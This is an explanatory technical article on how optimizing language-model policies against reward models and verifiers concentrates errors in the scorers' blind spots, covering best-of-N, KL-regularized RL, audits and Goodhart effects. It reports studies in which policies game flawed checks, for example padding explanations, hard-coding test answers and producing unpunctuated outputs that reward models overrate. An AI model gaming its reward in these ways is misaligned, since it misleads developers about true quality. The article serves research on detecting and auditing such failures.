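# How optimizing a policy against a reward model concentrates its failures in the model's blind spots

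## Reward models, policies and audits

A reward model takes a prompt and an output, such as a question and a chatbot's answer, and returns a number meant to predict how a person would judge the output. Developers of large language models use these scores during training, adjusting the language model so that its outputs score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers sometimes also use the scores after training, generating several outputs and delivering the one with the highest score.

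The language model being optimized is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for whatever selects actions. For each prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible output, and it generates an answer by sampling from that distribution. The *reference policy* is the model before optimization against the reward model.

A reward model returns a number called a *proxy score*. Developers care about *true quality*, which they can learn only through slower and better judgment, and the proxy score sometimes doesn't match it. When a reward model gives a bad output a high score, optimization makes the policy more likely to produce that output, and a developer who watches only the scores will think the policy has improved.

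### Why a scorer stands in for people

According to *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), one human preference label costs roughly $1.30 to $1.55, compared with one to two cents when language models both write the conversations and label them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used 26 million labelled pairs of outputs for the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Those labels would cost about $34 million at $1.30 each, or about $260,000 at one cent each. The team used human annotators only in a first stage that gathered around a million pairs, and language models supplied many of those labels too, working from human examples.

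Delay is also an obstacle to having people score every output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical smaller contract for preference data as costing around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and a wait of some weeks before annotators with mathematical or coding skills are available. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each output soon after the policy generates it, because the next update depends on it. A run of 1,000 updates with 500 outputs each needs 500,000 scores. Developers therefore pay people for a limited set of judgments, fit a model to them, and use the model to extrapolate to outputs that nobody has judged.

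### Fitting the scorer to comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two outputs and marks the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to give the preferred outputs higher numbers than the rejected ones.

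The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores two summaries of a news story, giving summary A 2.0 and summary B 0.5. The formula converts the difference of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 that a person would choose A. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores hardly change. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70 and the correction to the score difference is about four and a half times as large.

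The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the same data equally well, so a score of 2.0 does not mean the answer is good in absolute terms. The labels are also relative. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, since annotators sometimes pick the less bad of two wrong answers. A reward model fitted to many such pairs may well learn to reward whatever makes a wrong answer look better.

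### Pass/fail verifiers

For some tasks, a developer can score outputs with a check instead of fitting a reward model. The check might run a program against unit tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a check, called a *verifier*, to provide the score. For convenience, we can treat a verifier as a reward model with two scores, 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

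A verifier doesn't have to extrapolate from a sample of human judgments, and a pass means the same thing on every prompt, but it still has gaps. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit. Such code is an *accepted error*, a bad output that the verifier passes or, with graded scores, one that the reward model ranks highly. The *hacked share* is the fraction of accepted outputs that are accepted errors. If 60 of 100 programs pass and 6 of those 60 are wrong, the hacked share is 10%. If 30 of the 60 are wrong, the hacked share is 50%, but the average reward is still 0.6 because every passing output earns the same reward.

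### Two ways to optimize against a score

The simpler method, *best-of-N*, draws N outputs from the policy for one prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It doesn't change the policy's parameters. Suppose a reference policy can produce only the two summaries above, each half the time. With N = 4, best-of-N returns summary A unless all four draws are B, so A is returned 15 times in 16.

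Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The training program samples prompts, generates outputs, scores them, and adjusts the parameters so that higher-scoring outputs become more probable, then repeats with the altered policy. Left unchecked, this can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance. The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

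$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an output, $r$ is the proxy score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

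The distance $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, draw outputs from the optimized policy, ask of each how many times more probable it is now than under the reference policy, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average. The result is in nats, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. In symbols,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

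If a policy goes from an even split between the two summaries to 95% A and 5% B, its KL divergence from the reference policy is $0.95\ln 1.9+0.05\ln 0.1$, or about 0.49 nats. For a policy that always produces A, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. If the reference policy had produced A only one time in a thousand, the divergence for always producing it would be $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. The penalty is larger for outputs that were rarer under the reference policy, regardless of whether they are good.

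The objective has an exact solution, which both Lambert and Liu, Shi and Sun derive:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. So the ideal optimized policy is the reference policy with each output reweighted by an exponential of its score. For the two summaries, $\beta=1$ gives A a probability of 82%, and $\beta=0.5$ gives it 95%. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows what the approximation is heading for.

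*Optimization pressure* is how hard either method selects for proxy score. Researchers measure it by N, KL divergence or the number of training steps. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which more pressure still raises the proxy score but lowers true quality. Researchers have fitted curves to its onset.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Now suppose that summary A contains an invented quotation that doesn't affect its score from the reward model, and that B is the better summary. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimized policy produces A 95% of the time, up from 50%. A's score is an *overestimate* because it is higher than A's true quality warrants. A *blind spot* is a set of outputs that a reward model scores well above their true quality.

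An *underestimate* is the opposite mistake, a good output with a low score. Optimization makes such outputs rarer, so the policy produces less good work than it could have. It also makes overestimated outputs more common, which is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Direct evidence for this asymmetry is hard to get because it requires knowing the true quality of every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an artificial task. A language model with 4 billion parameters explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program can compute which features of the request determined the decision. The researchers trained the model against deliberately flawed verifiers. One rewarded an explanation when the features it cited were enough to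 determine the decision, so citing extra, irrelevant features never lowered the score. After 150 training steps, that verifier's average score was 0.940, while the true score had dropped from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 held-out cases. The model had started citing unnecessary features. One late explanation cites eight when three determine the decision.

To compare flawed verifiers, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each one's *selection error*, the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. For the same selection error, verifiers whose scores were too high on average did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers whose scores were too low. Verifiers that scored too high also did more damage in a replication, but the uncertainty was too wide to test the size of the ratio.

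They also cite a result that seems to conflict with this. Mitsuhashi and colleagues added random verifier errors to grade-school mathematics problems and found that wrongly rejecting good answers hurt training more than wrongly accepting bad ones. The results probably differ because random acceptances follow no pattern for training to reinforce, whereas padding raises the score every time. If so, the dangerous overestimates are the systematic ones on answers the policy can produce.

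Large reward models also overestimate the quality of some outputs. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find outputs that a target reward model scored highly and a second one scored low. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one of which had 340 billion parameters. The highly scored outputs included answers with no punctuation and answers with random text in the middle.

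### Tested on one distribution, used on another

Developers typically test a reward model before using it by counting how often it agrees with the human choice on comparisons held back from training. The outputs in those comparisons come from the reference policy or a pool of other models, so the measured accuracy is an average over outputs of that kind. Optimization then shifts the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly, and the average may not reflect the reward model's accuracy on those outputs.

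The exact solution above shows how far apart the two distributions can be. Suppose the reference policy produces a peculiar kind of output once in a thousand draws, and the reward model overrates it enough to score it 1.5 points above everything else. A test set will contain hardly any of these outputs, so getting all of them wrong barely lowers the reward model's accuracy. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies their odds by $e^{15}$, more than three million, and they make up nearly all of the optimized policy's output.

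A reward model's test scores are a weak guide to how well it performs elsewhere. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, brought no consistent gain on seven newer ones. They also cite earlier studies in which RewardBench scores were weakly or even inversely related to results once the reward model was in use. Lambert recommends collecting comparisons on outputs from the current policy or closely related models, though he adds that the need for this is not well documented.

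### What an audit adds

An *audit* obtains a trusted label of true quality for chosen outputs, either from a person or from a stronger check. Trusted labels are more expensive than reward model scores, so the reward model scores every output and people check a small part. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses the same arrangement for preference labels, with a few from people and many more from an AI judge. It defines bias as any difference between the judge's preferences and human ones.

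Moya and colleagues prove that logging every prompt, output and score cannot replace an audit when a pass/fail verifier never rejects a correct answer. Suppose two training runs have the same prompts, verifier and starting policy, but every accepted answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The verifier returns the same passes in both and the updates follow the same rule, so the logs have the same distribution. No monitor that uses only the logs can distinguish the two runs. A person who reads the logged answers and spots a wrong one is using knowledge from outside the verifier, which already counts as an audit.

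Experimenters can rarely afford large-scale human audits, so many use a *gold reward model*, a stronger scorer whose scores they treat as the truth. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, relabelled a human preference dataset with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. Such an experiment cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with human judges.

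Auditors with a limited labelling budget can use existing statistical methods to choose which comparisons to label, and Liu, Shi and Sun review several. In the Bradley-Terry model, other things being equal, a comparison is most informative when the predicted probability is near one half. A pair with predicted odds of 99 to 1 provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as an even one. Choosing comparisons this way is sensible for fitting a reward model whose form is roughly right, but it directs annotators away from the outputs on which the reward model is confident and wrong.

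An error rate found among top-scoring outputs applies to those outputs and may not hold for the policy that the next round of training produces. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that even a routine check on fresh outputs can end up measuring something different as the policy improves. Auditors with a fixed number of human checks therefore need to decide which outputs people should check and work out what the results show.

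## How selecting by score concentrates errors

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, 500 of them bad, and a reward model with a pass mark rejects 475 of the bad ones and passes all the good ones. This leaves 525 programs, of which 25 are bad, so the error rate falls from 50% to just under 5%. But all 25 of those bad programs scored above the pass mark, so the share of bad programs that the reward model misjudged rises from 5% in the original batch to 100% in the filtered one.

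The 100% figure is true by definition. A bad program survives only if the filter wrongly accepts it, so every surviving error is a wrong acceptance, however accurate the reward model is.

The number and kind of errors that survive filtering are both empirical questions. Suppose 480 of the 500 bad programs crash, while the other 20 run smoothly and return a hard-coded answer that matches the tests. If the filter rejects 475 of the crashing programs and none of the hard-coded ones, hard-coding goes from 4% of the errors to 80%. A developer who had studied the unfiltered failures would have spent nearly all of that time on crashes. If the filter had instead missed 5% of each kind, 24 crashing programs and one hard-coded one would have survived, leaving the mix unchanged. So one kind of error becomes a larger share of the total only when the filter is worse at detecting that kind, and someone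 has to examine the surviving programs to find out whether it is.

### The same verifier on harder tasks

The error rate after filtering also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 outputs are correct, it accepts on average 475 correct outputs and 25 wrong ones, so 5% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If only 1% are correct, it accepts on average 9.5 of the 10 correct outputs and 49.5 of the 990 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

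In general, if a fraction $p$ of outputs are correct and the verifier accepts correct outputs at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, then

$$\text{hacked share}=\frac{f(1-p)}{\tau p+f(1-p)}.$$

This matters for anyone who keeps sampling until an answer passes, because needing many attempts suggests that the task is hard. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, call the result false-positive amplification. They assume a verifier that never rejects a correct answer and accepts wrong ones at a constant rate. If that rate is 5% and half of the attempts at a problem pass, the best estimate is that about 5% of the passing answers are wrong. The estimate rises to 37% if one attempt in eight passes, and to 79% if one in sixteen does. At one in twenty, the verifier's mistakes alone would account for every pass.

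Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a verifier compared the final answers with a reference. The team grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. On the harder problems, every attempt failed until the first pass. Three mathematics PhDs then re-marked 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group a solution came from. They judged 28% of the passing solutions wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight.

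With 100 solutions per group, the difference between the first two figures could be sampling error, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large for that. The rise is still smaller than the simple theory implies. If the verifier's error rate were constant, and high enough to make 28% of passes wrong at a pass rate of one half, every pass would be wrong at a pass rate of one in eight. The error rate presumably varies by problem, as Rao and colleagues concede it would in practice. For instance, a guess is more likely to match a multiple-choice answer than an open-ended one.

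The error rate also depends on what counts as wrong. The verifier checked only final answers, and many of the failures that concern Rao and colleagues are correct answers with broken reasoning. In one of their examples from another model, a solution about the square root of 2 degenerates into strings of unrelated words and then states the expected 2.414. They also used two language models as judges, with instructions to fail any solution whose reasoning didn't support its answer, but they don't state the rule the mathematicians used. The share of solutions the judges failed also rose across the groups, from 12% to 24% for one judge and from 7% to 13% for the other. Both judges' rates were about half the human rate or less, so a developer who used a language model for the re-check would have found far fewer failures than the mathematicians did.

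### Why wrong acceptances set a ceiling

Drawing more outputs doesn't lower the hacked share on a given task. Suppose a developer draws N outputs and delivers one at random from those the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact probability that the developer delivers a correct output:

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big).$$

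Here $a=\tau p$ is the probability that a single draw is correct and passes, and $s=\tau p+f(1-p)$ is the probability that it passes. The bracketed term is the probability that at least one of the N draws passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the verifier's *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. On the 1% task above, precision is 16%. With 256 draws, the policy produces at least one correct output 92% of the time, but the developer delivers a correct one only 16% of the time.

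A verifier with the opposite fault rejects half of the correct outputs and never accepts a wrong one. On the same task, it delivers a correct output 72% of the time after 256 draws and 92% of the time after 512. A perfect verifier reaches 92% after 256, so the wrong rejections double the number of draws needed but do no other harm. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, the accuracy of best-of-N can never exceed $p/(p+(1-p)f)$ if the verifier's only errors are wrong acceptances, but tends to 1 as N grows if its only errors are wrong rejections.

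That split holds only if the verifier has one kind of fault. Once a verifier accepts some wrong outputs, rejecting correct ones also lowers the ceiling, since $\tau$ appears in the precision. When correct outputs are rare, reducing wrong acceptances still helps far more. In the 1% example, halving the rate of wrong acceptances raises the ceiling from 16% to 28%, while halving the rate of wrong rejections raises it by less than half a point. If the verifier rejects *every* correct answer to a question, perhaps because its reference answer is wrong, more sampling won't help.

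Some widely used scorers often accept wrong work, which is the more harmful kind of error. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the finished answer. In Agrawal and colleagues' benchmark results, Qwen-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind, accepts 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. If half of the steps it sees are correct, 42% of the steps it accepts are wrong. The researchers attribute its leniency partly to training data. In PRM800K, a common source of labelled steps, 73% of the steps are correct, although only 14% of the complete solutions are, so a scorer can do well in training by tending to accept steps. GenPRM-7B, another model in the comparison, errs more in the other direction, rejecting nearly half of correct steps and accepting about a quarter of wrong ones.

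Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the effect of wrong verdicts by randomly flipping a verifier's verdicts at various rates. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school mathematics problems, and 20.9% of the answers were correct. Hou then used the altered verifier to pick one answer per problem. The last column below shows what Iyengar's formula gives if every problem has the same 20.9% success rate.

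| Verdicts flipped | Accuracy of best-of-32 | Formula, all problems equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 70% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 38% |
| 50% | 21.1% | 21% |

A verifier that was right nine times in ten gave up 24 points of accuracy. At 50% the verdicts carry no information and selection does no better than a single random draw. Hou also tried a verifier that checked only whether an answer had the required format, and it reached 21.3%, about the same as a coin flip. (The same 10% flips cost reinforcement learning nothing measurable, for reasons to do with how training averages rewards.)

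### Where independence fails

The formula in the last column is too optimistic because it treats the problems as interchangeable. Draws may be independent for any one problem, but problems differ greatly in difficulty. Nearly all accepted answers are wrong on problems the model almost never solves, and the easy problems can't compensate because they were already close to their maximum.

Iyengar shows how large this effect can be. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because different models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual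 problems have a correlation of 0.80.

Verifiers also share mistakes. In the data that Iyengar analyzes, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a subset of the same benchmark, are accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Hou's flips had no such pattern. If every verdict had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three would cut the error rate to 2.8%, but when most judges accept the same wrong answer, the vote will usually accept it too.

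A majority vote can even lower precision. Suppose judges accept each correct answer 90% of the time, 30% of the wrong answers are plausible enough to pass 80% of the time, and the rest never pass. If half of the answers are correct, a single judge's precision is 79%. A majority vote of a very large panel accepts all the correct answers and all the plausible wrong ones, so precision falls to 77%. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the ceiling exactly when they multiply wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions, so a developer would have to test for it on each task.

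### A blind spot at the top of the scale

So far all accepted outputs have been on a par. Most reward models give graded scores, though, and best-of-N keeps the single highest one. Suppose a blind spot holds 0.1% of the outputs a policy produces. All of these outputs are bad, and the reward model scores them above everything else. Best-of-N returns one of them whenever at least one turns up among the N draws, which happens with probability

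$$1-(0.999)^N.$$

If 1 in 1,000 of the policy's outputs is bad, the chance that N random outputs include at least one bad one is 1.6% at N = 16, 23% at N = 256 and 98% at N = 4,096. Someone who reads 100 random outputs has a 90% chance of seeing none.

With a pass/fail verifier, the share of hacked outputs on a given task stayed the same however many outputs the developer drew. When the developer instead picks the highest-scoring of N outputs, the share of errors in what they deliver grows with N. In Iyengar's analysis, as N increases, the accuracy of picking the top score approaches the precision in the highest band of scores the policy can reach, and the average precision over all accepted outputs no longer matters. But if a reward model is most reliable where its scores are highest, picking the top score does better than picking at random from the outputs above a pass mark.

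In an experiment that resembles the blind-spot calculation, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers in a training set with "0", so that the verifier would pass a wrong answer of 0 on those problems. Sampling produced an answer matching a corrupted label 4.3% of the time with two draws per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. If each draw had an independent 2.2% chance of matching, two draws would give 4.3% and 16 would give 30%. The two measured figures come from separate training runs and the fit may be partly luck, but drawing more samples is enough to explain the increase.

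One bad overestimate is enough to do this damage, whereas underestimates have to be widespread. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a version of this for any choice made by score. Let $f(x)$ be the true quality of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its score. Let $x^*$ be the best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest score. Then

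$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\inf_x\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big)+\sup_x\Big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\Big).$$

The left side is the quality lost by trusting the scores. On the right, "inf" takes the smallest value over all options and "sup" takes the largest. The first term is small as long as one good option has a score that isn't much too low, even if all the others are scored too low. The second term is small only if no option has a score that is much too high. This is a worst-case bound, and actual losses can be much smaller. In best-of-N, the options are only the N outputs drawn, so a rare blind spot does little harm at N = 16.

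### The optimizer's curse

Selection inflates scores even when the scorer has no blind spot and its errors average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this for analysts who estimate the value of several projects and pick the one with the highest estimate. In their example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three projects all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is still 0.85 on average, which is 0.85 more than the chosen project is worth. Auction researchers had noticed a similar problem decades earlier and called it the winner's curse, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) recount in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*.

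The three projects were equally good, so no choice among them was better than another. When options differ in true value, a high score partly reflects real quality. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of the paper's simulation results, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

A simple model separates the earned part of a score from the rest. Let the true quality of a policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_q^2$, and let the reward model add an independent normal error with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$. For an output with score $r$, the expected quality and the expected error are

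$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]=\mu+k\,(r-\mu),\qquad \mathbb{E}[e\mid r]=(1-k)(r-\mu),\qquad k=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

The fraction $k$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and scoring error each have a variance of 1, then $k$ is one half, and an output that scores 2 points above the mean is on average 1 point better than the mean and overrated by 1 point.

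Both expressions increase with $r$. In the same example, the best of 4 draws has an average score of about 1.46, made up of 0.73 points of extra quality and 0.73 points of overestimation. For the best of 16, the score is about 2.50 and each part is 1.25. The extra quality and the overestimation have both grown by about 70%. The outputs are getting better at half the rate that the scores suggest, but a developer who saw only the growing overestimation might conclude that they were getting worse.

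This depends on choosing among outputs from one fixed distribution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes a case where quality falls. A language model proposes changes to its own instructions and keeps a change if it scores better on a small set of test questions. Suppose a change makes the system one point worse, and its score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The system adopts the change only when the error is above one point, and the average error in those cases is 1.53 points. The adopted changes therefore appear to help by about half a point on average, although each makes the system one point worse. A gap between score and quality can appear whether quality is rising or falling, so finding out which is happening requires measuring true quality.

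Hu and Tang had such a measurement because they could score instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. When the loop chose among rewrites using 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those 16 than on the held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. They also tested the normal model by comparing the winning rewrite's measured lead over the average candidate with its lead on held-out questions. The model's predicted ratio between these leads was off by 0.064 on average across nine settings. The model overestimated how reliable scores were when a few rewrites were extremely bad, because a normal distribution has hardly any such extremes.

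The noise in these loops comes from using too few questions, so adding questions reduces it. A reward model's errors usually can't be averaged away like that, because the model typically gives the same output the same score, and so the same overestimate, every time.

Smith and Winkler propose replacing each raw score with its expected true value, which in the normal model means shrinking it toward the mean by the factor $k$. If $k$ is the same for every output, this removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-N returns the same output. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are known to be less reliable than others. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and one output scores 3 with an error variance of 3, while another scores 2 with an error variance of 1. The shrunken scores are 0.75 and 1, so the second output wins. To use this correction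 against a blind spot, a developer would need to know that the reward model is unreliable there.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four types of effect through which optimizing a measure can break its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that several often occur together.

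The optimizer's curse is the *regressional* kind of Goodhart effect, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. Hou's random flips are also of this kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in building AI agents, suggests that this kind is the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian shrinkage can be used against it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether it has much to do with Goodhart's original observation that statistical regularities collapse when people use them for control. The normal model supports that objection, because the relationship between score and quality doesn't collapse in it. An extra point of score predicts the same extra quality at the top of the range as in the middle.

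The blind spot holding 0.1% of outputs produces an *extremal* effect, in which selection pushes outputs into a region where score and quality are no longer related as they are in typical outputs. This change can be abrupt, so typical outputs give little warning of it. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

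A *causal* effect arises when a score relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selection then yields longer answers that are no more informative. In that paper's experiments, this effect would look much like a regressional effect.

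Finally, an *adversarial* effect requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out this kind of effect on the grounds that the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold once models could. The critic of the taxonomy finds this category too broad to be very useful. For example, the policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained to attack reward models was adversarial by design, but a policy trained only to raise its score could arrive at the same unpunctuated answers, and an auditor reading them could not tell which kind of effect had produced them.

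How much harm extra selection does also depends on the shape of the error distribution, so the four kinds alone don't determine it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the distribution's tail determines whether over-optimizing a measure is merely useless or harmful.

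## When searching harder makes outputs worse

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to score solutions to grade-school math problems, then used it to pick the highest-scoring solution from many attempts at each problem. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell.

The optimizer's curse can't explain such a fall, because in the previous section's normal model, quality keeps rising with every extra draw, though more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the highest-scoring outputs must be worse than those scoring just below them.

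### True quality by score rank

Take all the outputs a policy could produce for a prompt and order them by proxy score. Let $u$ be the fraction of outputs that score lower than a given one, so that an output with $u=0.99$ beats 99% of the others, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at rank $u$. A single random output is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N has a rank below $u$ only if all N draws do, which happens with probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, $Nu^{N-1}$, so the expected true quality of best-of-N is

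$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to choose N, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases a test of reward models on it.

With N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of outputs 47% of the time and from the top 5% 96% of the time. It comes from the bottom 90% about once in 850 tries. At this N, it hardly matters how well a reward model orders the lower 95% of outputs. The scores themselves don't appear in the formula, so doubling them all, or squashing them between 0 and 1 without changing their order, doesn't change which output best-of-N picks.

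For example, $V(N)$ rises and then falls if quality equals rank, $Q(u)=u$, except in the top 1%, where every output is worthless.

| N | Winner's average score rank | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.08 |

Ten draws are worth having. With 64, the developer has paid for 63 extra outputs and gained almost nothing over a random one.

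The value of one more draw has a simple form too. A new draw changes the result only if it outscores the best so far. For any rank $u$, the chance that the best of the first N lies below $u$ and the new draw lies above it is $u^N(1-u)$. Adding up the rises and falls in $Q$, each weighted by that chance, gives

$$V(N+1)-V(N)=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

The weights are never negative, so if $Q$ never falls, $V(N)$ never falls. The weight is greatest at $u=N/(N+1)$, so whether an 11th draw helps depends mostly on how quality changes around the 91st percentile of scores, and whether a 101st helps depends mostly on how it changes around the 99th.

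Gui and colleagues prove that $V(N)$ can't have more turning points than $Q$. If $Q$ rises to a peak and then falls, $V(N)$ has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first N where another draw doesn't help. Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that $V(N)$ has at most one turning point for *any* bounded true quality, but this can't be right as stated. Suppose outputs have quality 1 if their reward is between the 70th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and quality 0 otherwise. Expected quality then rises from 0.20 at N = 1 to 0.43 at N = 5, falls to 0.07 at N = 30 and rises again to 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it has at least two turning points.

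The usual accuracy tests for reward models are of little use for predicting how best-of-N sampling will perform beyond N = 2. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that drawing two outputs instead of one helps exactly when a random correct output outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, which is roughly what a pairwise accuracy test measures. At large N, the outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring correct output beats the highest-scoring wrong one, and a reward model can do well on average pairs but still get that comparison wrong.

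### Errors that don't depend on quality

Whether $Q$ turns down at the top depends on how fast large errors become rare. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are correct, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. The score is the quality plus a random error whose distribution is the same for both. An output that scores 10 is either correct, with an error of 9, or wrong, with an error of 10. The odds that it is correct are therefore the density of errors at 9 divided by the density at 10.

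The table shows the share of outputs at each score that are correct under three error distributions. The Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution has a scale of 1 and falls off exponentially. The last column uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
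|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A high score is very strong evidence of a correct output when the reward model's errors are Gaussian, because an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99, so a score of 100 is hardly any evidence of quality.

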